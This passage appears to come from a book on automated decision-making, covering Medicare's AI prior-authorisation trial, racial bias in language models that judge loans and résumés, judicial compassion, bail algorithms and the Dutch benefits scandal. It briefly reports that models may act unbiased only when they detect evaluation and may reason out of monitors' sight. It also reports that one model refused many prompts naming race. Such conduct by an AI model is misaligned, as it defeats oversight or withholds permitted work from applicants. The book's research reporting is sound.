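Medicare itself began testing automated prior authorisation on 1 January 2026. The trial, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), covers more than a dozen procedures in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Six private technology companies review the requests and may use AI to do so. The argument for the trial is that traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, which gives them a reason to order more than patients need. Yaver (2026), a critic of the trial, acknowledges this in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*.

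Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes two safeguards in the trial. A clinician must review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. But the companies earn a share of the savings when a request does not lead to a paid claim, and the penalty depends on patients appealing. If patients appealed as rarely as those in Medicare Advantage do, a company that wrongly refused 100 people would face about 12 appeals. Even if it lost all of them, it would keep its payment for the other 88 cases.

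Between January and March, the agency that runs Medicare wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of denials, and demanded corrections from some. Private insurers' patients have never had problems inspected this quickly. The public saw the letters only in October, after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for them. An earlier batch of about 1,000 pages describes widespread delays and denials and includes reports of harm to patients, according to Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, published by the Foundation.

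*Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reported that in June, after the warnings, doctors and patients were still describing the trial as "horrendous" and full of red tape. Democratic lawmakers asked for more data the same month, according to *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026). Complaints alone cannot show whether the companies' error rates have fallen since the winter.

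In November, Brown University's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reported that researchers at Brown and the University of Minnesota had found a significant and immediate drop in the use of the affected services. Their study is the best evidence of an effect so far. Supporters can take the drop as a sign that the trial is cutting waste, and critics as a sign that patients are going without care they need. Some of the drop may come from doctors who stopped proposing the procedures because requesting approval had become too much trouble, and their patients will not appear in counts of denials or appeals. However, Medicare pays for these patients' later treatment, so it could check whether they end up in hospital more often than similar patients in the other 44 states.

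## Bias in language models that assess job and loan applicants

To re-run nH Predict, an outsider would need data and rules that a court has allowed UnitedHealth to withhold. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are much easier to test, because anyone with an account can send one the same job application a thousand times with small changes. Tracing their faults is harder, because nobody specified what the models should look for in an applicant.

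### A model without a target variable

The manufacturer of the health-care algorithm removed most of its bias in a prototype by replacing the target variable. A language model has no target variable for any particular task. Its developers train it to predict the next word in a vast collection of web pages, books and other text, then adjust it by showing it the kind of answers they want. They don't build it from records of who repaid a mortgage. A bank that wants it to assess an applicant writes a prompt, which is a request in plain English.

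A language model's assessments of applicants can still be sensible. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo the details of 1,000 real mortgages, without the borrowers' race, and asked it for an interest rate on each. The model's rates correlated strongly with those the lenders had charged, and also with which borrowers later fell behind on their payments.

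If a language model treats Black applicants worse, there is no target variable to replace. Kleinberg and colleagues advise an auditor to look for the cause in the designer's choice of past cases, inputs and outcome. For a language model, the past cases are a large part of the internet and the outcome is the next word, so the advice doesn't narrow the search much. Anyone repairing the model has to find a change that works without first knowing what caused the bias.

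### One sentence against bias

Bowen and colleagues took 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022 and wrote six versions of each, one for every combination of two races (Black and white) and three credit scores (640, 715 and 790). They then asked GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. Versions of an application with the same credit score differed only in race, so the researchers did not have to choose which other characteristics to hold constant, a choice one might dispute in the Apple Card regression.

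The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants and suggested interest rates 0.35 points higher for them. The gaps were wider for people with weak credit, reaching 13.3 points in approvals and 0.47 points in interest rates for applicants with a credit score of 654. On an average loan of $334,000, that difference in rates would cost a Black borrower about $35,700 over 30 years.

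Seven other models, from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, also recommended higher rates for Black applicants. Larger models were not reliably fairer. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had a much wider gap in approvals than the smaller Claude 3 Sonnet. Opus also gave usable answers to only 74% of the prompts that described the applicant as Black, compared with nearly all that described the applicant as white. The unusable answers were often objections to the mention of race, but a bank that relied on Opus would still have left mainly Black applicants waiting for a decision.

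The researchers then added a sentence before each question: "You should use no bias in making this decision". With GPT-4 Turbo, this changed the gap in approvals by 8.6 points and the gap in interest rates by 0.214 points, so the gaps that remained were

−8.5 + 8.6 ≈ 0 points for approvals

0.352 − 0.214 ≈ 0.14 points for interest rates

The "no bias" sentence removed the first gap and about 60% of the second. A sentence telling the model to comply with fair-lending laws removed only about 70% of the first gap and 30% of the second. The vaguer "no bias" instruction worked better, which would have been hard to predict. It also lowered the average rate for white applicants by about 0.11 points, so it affected more than the treatment of race.

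Bowen and colleagues present testing a model, finding a disparity and fixing it as a routine that banks and regulators can repeat. Their fix is an instruction to the model, and few repairs could be easier to make. But they tested the instruction on applications that stated the applicant's race, which a lender would normally leave out. When they replaced race with a typically Black or white name, the gaps shrank to 1.3 points in approvals and 0.10 points in rates. When they gave only the applicant's city, the model's rates were 0.06 points higher for the city whose state has the largest share of Black residents than for the city whose state has the smallest.

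Withholding race may therefore have much of the effect that the sentence had. When the prompt did not mention race, the model's racial gap in rates on the 1,000 real mortgages disappeared after Bowen and colleagues accounted for credit risk. They don't expect banks to let an off-the-shelf chatbot make mortgage decisions, and the models they tested date from early 2024. Another mortgage experiment, *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), changed only the applicant's stated race in simulated applications. It cautions against relying on changes to the prompt alone.

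### Instructions that failed in longer prompts

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested several models on real résumés for information-technology jobs. They used names and pronouns to signal race and gender, much as the 2004 résumé experiment used names. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. The longest ran to several paragraphs, and another explicitly prohibited both discriminating against historically disadvantaged groups and favouring them.

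In short prompts, the instructions worked. Then the researchers added details an employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, the bias of the model Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. Three leading commercial models at the time, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points between Black and white candidates when they had to answer only yes or no.

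The gaps ran in the opposite direction from those in the mortgage study and those of the employers in 2004. Whenever the longer prompts produced a bias, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The bias remained about as large when Karvonen and Marks deleted the passages about diversity taken from Meta's careers page. Models from different companies erred in the same direction.

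The effects of small changes to the prompt were hard to predict. Requiring the commercial models to write out their reasoning first removed the racial bias, but adding that the employer would interview only the top 10% of candidates brought it back.

Karvonen and Marks's results show that a successful test on a short prompt is weak evidence about a longer one. They don't show that the "no bias" sentence fails on mortgages, because the study tested hiring. The study's prompts still left out a detailed job description, which almost any real employer would include.

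An employer doesn't have to test every possible prompt, though. It can test the one it uses, and test again whenever someone edits it. Suppose that changing the name on a résumé alters the decision 10% of the time, in one direction or the other. With 4,000 different résumés, the standard error of the measured gap would be about

√(0.10 / 4,000) ≈ 0.005

or half a percentage point. By comparison, the standard error for one company in the large field experiment on American employers was about 2.7 points. A computer could run all 8,000 applications overnight without wasting any recruiter's time.

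### Two explanations for one résumé

Reading the models' explanations does not reveal their bias. Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning for any mention of race or gender, first by keyword and then with GPT-4o, and found none, even where the decisions were clearly biased.

Researchers looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason at length before answering. In one setting, it recommended Black and female candidates for interview 10 to 11 percentage points more often than white and male candidates. On 63 résumés, its decision changed when the name and pronouns were changed, and there was no mention of either in its reasoning.

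One of the 63 résumés described a military computer specialist with about 20 years of experience and an engineering degree. When the name on it was Tamika Williams, the model offered an interview, and its explanation mentioned the government background and unpolished format but called the skills transferable. When the name was Todd Baker, the model rejected the applicant, citing the government background and the "outdated resume format".

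Either explanation would look reasonable by itself. One pair proves little, because almost any change might alter a close decision, so the evidence of bias comes from the average over many pairs. But the example shows why a model's stated reasons can't be relied on to explain its decision. A lender that copied such an explanation into the notice that US law requires could give a refused applicant a reason that had little to do with the refusal.

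### Editing the model's internal numbers

Karvonen and Marks then tried to repair the models from the inside. Between reading words and producing them, a language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations, which it recalculates in a series of layers. The researchers looked for the pattern in these numbers that corresponded to race and neutralised it. In each layer, the procedure runs as follows:

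1. Give the model many invented applications, some from white applicants and some from Black applicants, and record the activations. Average them separately for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by how much that number usually varies, so that a few large ones don't dominate, and scale the whole list to length 1. This list, **u**, is the "race direction".
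3. Measure how far each group's average lies along **u**, and take the midpoint, *b*.
4. When the model reads a real résumé, measure how far its activations, **v**, lie along **u**, and shift them to the midpoint.

The last step replaces **v** with

**v**′ = **v** − (**v** · **u** − *b*) **u**

Suppose a model had only two activations, which vary equally. If the group averages are (5, 5) and (2, 1), the difference is (3, 4), and scaling it to length 1 gives **u** = (0.6, 0.8). The averages lie at 7 and 2 along this direction, so *b* is 4.5. Now suppose a résumé produces the activations (6, 4) with a white name and (3, 0) with a Black name. These lie at 6.8 and 1.8 along **u**. Shifting each to 4.5 gives (4.62, 2.16), so the rest of the model receives the same numbers for either name and has to make the same decision.

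The match is not exact, because real activations contain thousands of numbers and two names rarely differ along just one direction. Karvonen and Marks made the same edit for gender, and applied both edits to every word or part of a word in every layer. In the four models they edited, the remaining gaps were usually under 1 percentage point and always under 2.5.

The edit also reduced a bias that hiding names cannot remove. Even without names, the models favoured candidates who belonged to alumni groups of Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those with ties to Georgetown or Emory. The edit greatly reduced this gap, although the researchers had found the race direction in invented applications unrelated to these colleges. This is good evidence that the direction captures something more general than a list of names.

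### Side effects of the edit

An earlier attempt of this kind, which Karvonen and Marks cite, removed about half of the bias in two smaller models and did not generalize well to differently worded prompts. The first version of their own method removed the race and gender directions instead of shifting activations to a midpoint, and it left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The final version still did some damage, but much less.

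| Model | Score on a general knowledge test, before and after | Candidates accepted with the longer prompt, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the removal of bias, but that can hardly be the whole explanation for Gemma-3 12B. If one race has a 12-point advantage, which is about the largest average gap they report, the overall acceptance rate is only 6 points below that of the favoured group. An equal advantage for women would add another 6. Raising everyone to the level of the most favoured candidates would therefore increase acceptances by about 12 points, but they rose by 13.5. The edit seems to have made the model more lenient in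 general, and an employer using the edited model would have interviewed a quarter more people.

Only someone who has a copy of the model can edit it this way. Karvonen and Marks edited four models that anyone can download. An employer that rents a commercial model can change the prompt but must rely on the vendor to change the model itself. A vendor's repair could reach thousands of employers at once, along with any side effects the vendor had missed.

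The edit also can't close the kind of gap that Relman Colfax measured in Upstart's loan model, which never received an applicant's race.

### How far anyone can see inside

Karvonen and Marks reduced the bias without finding out how a model gets from a résumé to a decision. They also tried to predict which models would become biased in longer prompts from internal signals related to race and gender. Models with more of these signals seemed to show more bias in those prompts. But the researchers had few models and many ways to analyse them, and they could not consistently predict which instructions would fail.

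*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), a more recent study of mortgages, suggests why such a prediction would be useful. It used 1,500 pairs of invented applications with matching finances and different names, and reports that models can make fair decisions on such pairs while biased associations remain inside them. Those associations harm nobody if the decisions stay fair, but a new prompt might cause them to affect decisions, as the text from Meta's careers page apparently did in the hiring tests.

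Researchers have become less ambitious about explaining these models completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer them and towards more practical problems. Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that a full account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to get, and that the team now favours work that can improve safety within about 18 months.

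Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) introduced a more successful approach, which translates activations into ordinary language. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools, but its team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. Lindsey's examples of what needs monitoring are hacking and attempts to hide forbidden actions, and tools that catch these might still miss a biased hiring decision.

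Written reasoning may become even less informative. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of a predecessor. Tests with matched applications avoid this problem because they compare decisions and ignore explanations. But Karvonen and Marks point out that when a model can tell it is being evaluated, its behaviour alone may not show whether it is unbiased or only acting that way for the test.

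### Whether machines should meet a higher standard

Philosophers disagree about how much this should count against machines. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue that critics demand more transparency from machines than people provide. A judge can give reasons for a sentence, but those reasons don't describe what happened in her brain, and people often invent their reasons afterwards without realising it. In one experiment, Johansson and colleagues asked people to pick the more attractive of two faces, then secretly swapped the pictures and asked them to explain their choice. Most didn't notice the swap and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

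People explain their decisions to each other by naming the main factors, and Zerilli and colleagues conclude that explanations of this kind should usually be enough for a machine's decisions too. One form they recommend identifies a change that would have altered the outcome. For example, an insurer could tell a driver that she would have qualified for its cheapest rate if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night.

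The hiring experiment supports the claim by Zerilli and colleagues that people and machines both give unreliable reasons for their decisions. But it also shows an important advantage of a model, which is that it can be run again on an altered résumé. Running Todd Baker's résumé again with the name Tamika Williams and matching pronouns shows that this change would have got him an interview. Zerilli and colleagues recommend this sort of explanation. They wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had argued that algorithms could be more transparent than people. Kleinberg and colleagues came very close to arguing this the next year, because a hiring manager can't be re-run as a model can.

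Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend holding machines to a higher standard than people in some situations. Their main example is the crash of a Boeing 737 Max whose stability software relied heavily on a single sensor. To prevent the next crash, an engineer needs to know about the sensor. It would not help her to hear that the software "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply and "decided" to push its nose down. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that people can redesign software much more easily than a brain, which makes them more responsible for what the software does.

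The edit to the language models fits this argument well. The explanations about résumé formats were no help in repairing the bias, but measuring the models' activations led to a change that worked, and no employer could make a comparable change to a manager.

Günther and Kasirzadeh's other argument applies less well to language models. They say that some systems use features with no meaning in ordinary language, and that for these we should explain the design instead. But the people who built today's language models cannot fully explain the design either, so a law that required a complete explanation would effectively ban the models from hiring and lending decisions. Günther and Kasirzadeh ask only that decisions be as transparent as is feasible at a reasonable cost, and testing matched applications easily meets that condition.

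Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, thinks the comparison with people overlooks the danger that an opaque machine may discriminate in new ways. On this view, human minds are opaque too, but in ways that are stable and much the same from person to person, so we roughly know what to expect. The evidence partly supports this. Few people would have expected a description of company culture to create a bias, or models to favour a group in one study and penalise it in another. But human bias is less uniform than Hill suggests, since the large field experiment found that it varied widely between companies.

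Peters (2022) argues in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* that some human explanations deserve more trust because people often feel bound by the reasons they give. A manager who says she rejected Todd for his government background may stop herself from overlooking the same background in Tamika. A language model that assesses each application separately has no earlier explanation to stay consistent with. An employer could add the model's previous reasons to the next prompt, then use matched résumés to test whether the decisions became fairer or only the explanations became more consistent.

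## Compassion in judges and in the Dutch benefits scandal

A manager who feels bound by her own reasons will try to treat Tamika and Todd alike. But someone who appeals to compassion usually wants to be treated differently from others, as when a man who missed a deadline because his wife is ill asks the official to make an exception.

### What an appeal to compassion asks for

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle calls one answer to such a request equity. Laws are general, so cases arise that the lawmaker did not foresee. An equitable judge decides such a case as the lawmaker would have if he had known of it. Aristotle compares this to the lead ruler that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to fit the stone. If the deadline exists to stop people from stalling, and the man was not stalling, then letting him file late serves the rule's purpose. The exception corrects a fault in the rule,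 so an office could write it into its software once somebody noticed the need for it.

In *Equity and Mercy* (1993), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum asks for more than this. Drawing on Seneca as well as Aristotle, she describes a judge who follows an offender's life as a reader follows a character in a novel, and so sees the pressures and bad luck behind what he did. This judge may think the rule is good and the man broke it, and still favour a gentler punishment. The judge needs to know the man's history, which his file may not contain, although he could put it in a letter for a language model to read.

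In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy the people who judge others should be liable to be judged in the same way. A juror could one day be a defendant, but a machine could not, however accurate it becomes, so repairing its errors would not answer their objection. But many human officials come close to failing this test too. For example, a federal judge with a job for life is very unlikely ever to have to ask a welfare office for an extension.

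### A right to a human decision, or to human empathy

The legal scholar Aziz Huq rejects a general right to a human decision-maker, which could be one way to protect compassion. *A Right to a Human Decision* considers whether accuracy, a person's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning, or harm to others could justify such a right, and concludes that none of them does in general. Huq would usually prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a risk score is well calibrated if, for example, about 20 in every 100 people with a score of 20% go on to default. Huq uses the term more broadly, to cover due process, privacy and discrimination as well.

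He takes seriously O'Neil's story about Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was found only when one conscientious person looked into the result. Kindness may well have prompted that person to look, but Taylor needed a correct record, and a better system would have given her one without relying on anyone's kindness.

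Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, expects automated agencies to be more accurate and accountable than today's, but worries that they might be colder. To decide whether an official procedure is fair, the US Supreme Court usually weighs the interests at stake, the chance of reducing errors, and the cost. An automated system could easily pass that test without anyone listening to the person concerned.

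Still, Coglianese doesn't want a right to a human decision, because it would preserve all the faults of human deciders for the sake of one virtue. In a single office of the Social Security Administration, which pays disability benefits, the share of applicants who won their cases ranged from under 10% with one judge to over 90% with another. He proposes a right to human empathy instead. Machines would decide, and officials would spend the time they saved with the people affected. One study he cites found that US federal employees spend 2% of their working time communicating with people outside their agencies, or about 48 minutes in a 40-hour week. If automation freed four hours a week for this, that time would increase sixfold.

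An agency could also respond to automation by employing fewer people, and then nobody would have the extra four hours. Separating the listener from the decision creates a further problem. Suppose the man tells a sympathetic official about his wife, but the official cannot extend the deadline. He has gained something, since people accept an unwelcome outcome more readily if they feel officials treated them well. But he asked for an extension, and if he realises the conversation could never have produced one, he may feel worse than if he had filled in a form. By contrast, the insurers' doctors who signed denials in batches had the authority to make exceptions but no time to hear why they should.

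### A war-crimes appeal with two defendants

Judges have the authority and the time to act on compassion. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) tested what influences judges' decisions by giving US federal judges a realistic case to decide.

The case was a simplified version of a real appeal at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had supplied ammunition, fuel and officers' salaries to an allied army in Bosnia, knowing that the army was killing civilians. Both sides accepted these facts but disagreed about whether aiding a crime requires help "specifically directed" at that crime. The prosecution conceded that if it does, the general had to go free.

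Each judge had about 50 minutes to read the papers, decide the appeal and write a short explanation. The researchers randomly gave each judge a precedent that either supported the conviction or leaned against it. They also randomly described the general as either a conciliatory Croat who regretted the bloodshed or a hateful Serbian nationalist, though his character had no bearing on the legal question.

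Judges upheld the conviction at rates that differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants, while the precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and did not mention what the defendant was like. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) reports that 91 students from elite American law schools, unlike the judges, followed the precedent and ignored who the defendant was.

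Only 31 judges took part, though, so about 15 saw each defendant. With groups that small, the margin of error on a gap of this size is roughly 30 points in either direction. The effect shrank when the researchers extended the experiment to 299 judges in seven countries. Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020), in *Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, found a gap of nine points, which would arise by chance about 6% of the time if sympathy made no difference. That total includes 29 American judges. If their gap was still about 45 points, the gap among the other 270 judges was roughly

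(299 × 9 − 29 × 45) / 270 ≈ 5 points

which could easily be luck. And in a separate experiment with 61 federal judges and a car accident, Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, found no evidence that sympathy had any effect.

Other research does find that sympathy affects judges' decisions. In *Heart Versus Head* (2015), Andrew Wistrich, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Chris Guthrie gave trial judges short invented cases. Judges were more willing to cancel a credit-card debt if the borrower had run it up caring for a sick relative than if she had spent the money on a spring-break trip. Sympathy probably influences judges in some cases, but the 45-point gap does not reliably measure how much.

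### The same appeal before a language model

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the war-crimes appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o. As with the students, precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and the defendant's character did not. The researchers then tried to make it decide more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and telling it to consider sympathy. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary they had the language model Claude draft, GPT-4o would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant.

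The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports a reason that Posner suggested in a lecture in April 2026. Language models learn law from what he calls the "official story", the formal reasoning in published opinions. If judges are moved by a defendant but never write it down, as in the experiment, a model trained on their opinions cannot learn it. This would be the kind of fault in training data that Kleinberg and colleagues tell auditors to look for, but it would be hard to repair because the missing reasons do not exist in writing.

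Posner also described a newer experiment on the complicated question of which state's or country's law applies to a dispute. The human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes. He is not sure that this makes the models better judges, because law students are rigid too, and he asked whether we would want them as judges.

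A much larger study suggests that instructions can change how rigidly models apply the law. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, on six sets of short cases and about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to decide by justice, whereas the human participants balanced the two. Asking the models to consider sympathy made them somewhat less rigid, though still far more rigid than people.

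An office could therefore make these models lenient by changing one sentence in the prompt, but they would be far too lenient. Unlike Aristotle's judge, who considers the rule even when departing from it, these models disregard the deadline when the prompt mentions justice. The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may balance the rule against justice better. An office could check by using the researchers' method of giving the models and its staff the same cases.

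*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) tested how 26 language models judge whether various kinds of conduct are "reasonable", a flexible standard that much of the law relies on. The models' answers were generally similar to people's, but they sometimes treated the standard as a fixed rule, and they favoured governments and corporations more than people did. That bias could disadvantage a citizen appealing against a tax office.

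*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports that in sentencing, every model tested came closer to the judges' average than the judges did. The paper uses the average as a cautious stand-in for the right sentence, which nobody knows. But if three judges give 2, 4 and 9 years, a program that always answers "5" gets a perfect score on that case. The test is a good measure of consistency, but a judge who departed from the average because she noticed something her colleagues missed would score worse.

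### Mercy or favouritism

Spamann and Klöhn call the effect of sympathy a bias. Posner and Saran suspect that experienced judges may know when strictly following precedent would be unjust. Both readings are possible in general, but Spamann and Klöhn's seems much closer to the truth in the war-crimes case.

Equity cannot justify the gap. If the law on aiding crimes fits the general's conduct badly, it fits equally badly whether he is a Croat or a Serb, because he sent the same supplies to the same kind of army with the same knowledge. The gap also doesn't look much like the mercy that Nussbaum describes. The judges learned the general's nationality, his politics and his attitude afterwards, not about a hard childhood or an impossible choice that might explain what he had done. Remorse is a traditional ground for leniency, but mainly in sentencing. Wistrich and his co-authors note on The Volokh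 Conspiracy, a law blog, that judges must consider a defendant's background when they sentence him, but the judges in the experiment were still deciding whether the general was guilty.

The experiment also had no neutral defendant, so nobody can say whether the judges were lenient with the Croat or harsh with the Serb. If harshness accounted for half the gap, the judges' readiness to respond to the person hurt the Serb as much as it helped the Croat.

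Another result from the seven-country study makes it harder to credit the judges with special wisdom. After deciding the appeal, they chose a prison sentence. The instructions included an example sentence of 10, 25 or 40 years, picked at random, and judges who saw a larger number tended to give longer sentences. If an arbitrary number can influence a judge, the fact that something influenced her is weak evidence that it was a good reason.

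The credit-card case is more like real mercy, because the borrower's hardship explains why she ran up the debt. But the judge's kindness still comes at the expense of the lender, who had no part in the relative's illness. Whether the judge should show that kindness depends on how much room the law leaves her, and people who agree about all the facts can disagree about that.

### Bail judges who overrule a prediction

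In bail hearings, judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The law gives them wide discretion, and researchers can partly measure how they use it. Kleinberg and colleagues cite *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), an earlier study that three of them wrote with others, which compared New York's judges with an algorithm. According to the study, the city could in principle have jailed 42% fewer people with no increase in crime by jailing the riskiest defendants first. The "crime" that the algorithm predicted was mainly failure to return to court, the risk that judges had to consider under New York law.

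The researchers had to get around the selective labels problem, which is that nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. One of their methods relies on some judges being more lenient than others, and on chance largely determining who gets which judge. Suppose that lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and 18 of those 90 miss their court date. Strict judges release 80, of whom 14 miss it. The researchers take the lenient judges' 90, whose behaviour they know, and let the algorithm choose ten more to jail. If six of those ten missed court, the remaining 80 include 12 who did. The algorithm has then matched the strict judges' release rate with two fewer missed dates.

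Most of the people the city would have spared from jail were Black or Hispanic. If compassion means caring what happens to defendants, more accurate predictions could help them more than a great deal of kindness from judges.

Many judges may also use less of their discretion than they think. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, describes an old study of bail decisions. The judges said they weighed a defendant's record, job and local ties, but they appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later British experiment, a simple two-factor rule best described the decisions of about three-quarters of the participants. Replacing judges like these with an algorithm would take little individual consideration away from defendants. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) notes that whether simple rules would do better than judges' discretion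 is a separate question.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied that question where judges see a risk score and may overrule it. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most of them did no better than if they had overruled it at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and to react less to dramatic events.

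This minority makes it harder to decide what to do about discretion. In a hypothetical group of 100 judges, each of the 90 weaker ones causes one extra missed court date a year by overruling the score, and each of the ten stronger ones prevents four. Together they cause 90 − 40 = 50 more missed dates than the algorithm alone. Forbidding judges to overrule the score would prevent those 50. Letting only the ten best overrule it would be better still, with 40 fewer missed dates than the algorithm alone. But the court would have to test its judges as carefully as it tests its software, and a judge with few cases might look good or bad by luck.

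The study, like the audit of the invented office, counts mercy as error. If a judge releases a high-risk mother because her baby is a week old, and she then misses court, the release counts against the judge. To separate mercy from bad prediction, a court could ask judges to record why they overruled the score, though the war-crimes experiment suggests the court should not rely entirely on their answers.

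### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Discretion is of little use if officials believe they have none. In the Netherlands, the tax authority demanded that tens of thousands of families pay back the money it had given them towards childcare. Many fell into debt, and some lost their homes. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

The authority paid the benefit in advance and checked the details later. Parents had to cover a share of the cost. If a parent could not prove she had paid her full share, or her paperwork had a gap, the authority often reclaimed the whole year's benefit.

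An invented case shows how severe this was. A parent's childcare costs €13,000 a year, of which the benefit covers €12,000. She can prove payments of only €12,900. If her benefit fell in proportion, she would be entitled to

12,000 × (12,900 / 13,000) ≈ €11,908

and would owe €92. Under the authority's strict approach, she owed €12,000.

From 2013, the authority used a risk model, trained on past applications, to score new ones by how likely they were to contain errors. Those with the highest scores went to an official for checking. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, a use of nationality that the Dutch data protection authority later found unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) adds that the official was not told why the model had given a case a high score. She could look for errors but could not judge whether there was good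 reason to suspect the parent.

Some of the suspicion came from officials rather than the model. Officials investigating a childminding agency in Eindhoven, for example, stopped the benefits of hundreds of parents who used it, without first establishing what each of them had done wrong. Officials also classed many parents in the wider scandal as deliberately or grossly at fault, which prevented them from repaying in instalments.

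### The machine's part and the law's

The model affected whom the authority investigated, and the strict approach to repayment determined how much a small mistake would cost. Each did harm on its own, as the example of the invented parent shows.

| How the authority chose her case | Bill under the strict approach | Bill in proportion to the error |
|---|---|---|
| At random | €12,000 | €92 |
| Partly because of her nationality | €12,000, plus discrimination | €92, plus discrimination |

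Removing nationality from the model would have been right, but it would only have changed which parents received ruinous bills for trivial errors. The legislation behind the strict approach dated from 2005, eight years before the model, and had no general exception for hardship until parliament added one in 2020.

Parents could appeal to human judges. For years, the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted that the law required full repayment, however small the error. In October 2019 it changed course and ruled that parents who had paid part of the costs could keep a proportionate benefit, and that the authority could take their circumstances into account when it reclaimed money. Parliament had not yet changed the law, so the court could presumably have read it this way much earlier. A parliamentary inquiry, *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), blamed the legislature and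 the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. The Council of State later acknowledged that it had kept to its strict interpretation for too long.

This case is evidence against assuming that a human in the process will supply compassion. The families dealt with officials at every stage, and many could have explained their situation to a judge. But the officials and judges applied a harsh rule in nearly every case because they thought they had to. Their mistakes were correlated, much as a computer's are, because they all followed one reading of the law. The repair also resembled a software fix, since one court's ruling changed later decisions across the country, but the repair took more than a decade.

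At least one official tried to help. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote a memo warning that the agency had acted wrongly towards the parents in the Eindhoven case and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on it. The national ombudsman also called for compensation that year. Palmen understood what was happening to the families, but she lacked the power to stop it. A right to human empathy of the kind Coglianese proposes would have given parents more people like her to talk to, but they would still have owed the money.

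A more automated system could have been better or worse. If programmers had written the strict rule into software, the rule would have reached every parent even faster. But a program that computed proportionate bills would have treated the invented parent more gently than the officials did, without any compassion. A regulator could also have run the strict program on a file with €100 missing and seen at once that it produced a bill for €12,000. But anyone could have done the same calculation by hand. The size of the bills was known, and for years the people with the power to change them regarded them as correct.

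Redress has been slow, partly because it required reviewing so many old files. To speed it up, the government offered at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, regardless of the exact loss. A flat sum ignores the details of people's lives, as critics say algorithms do, but it reached many families sooner than a careful study of each case would have.

### Sympathy that a machine writes

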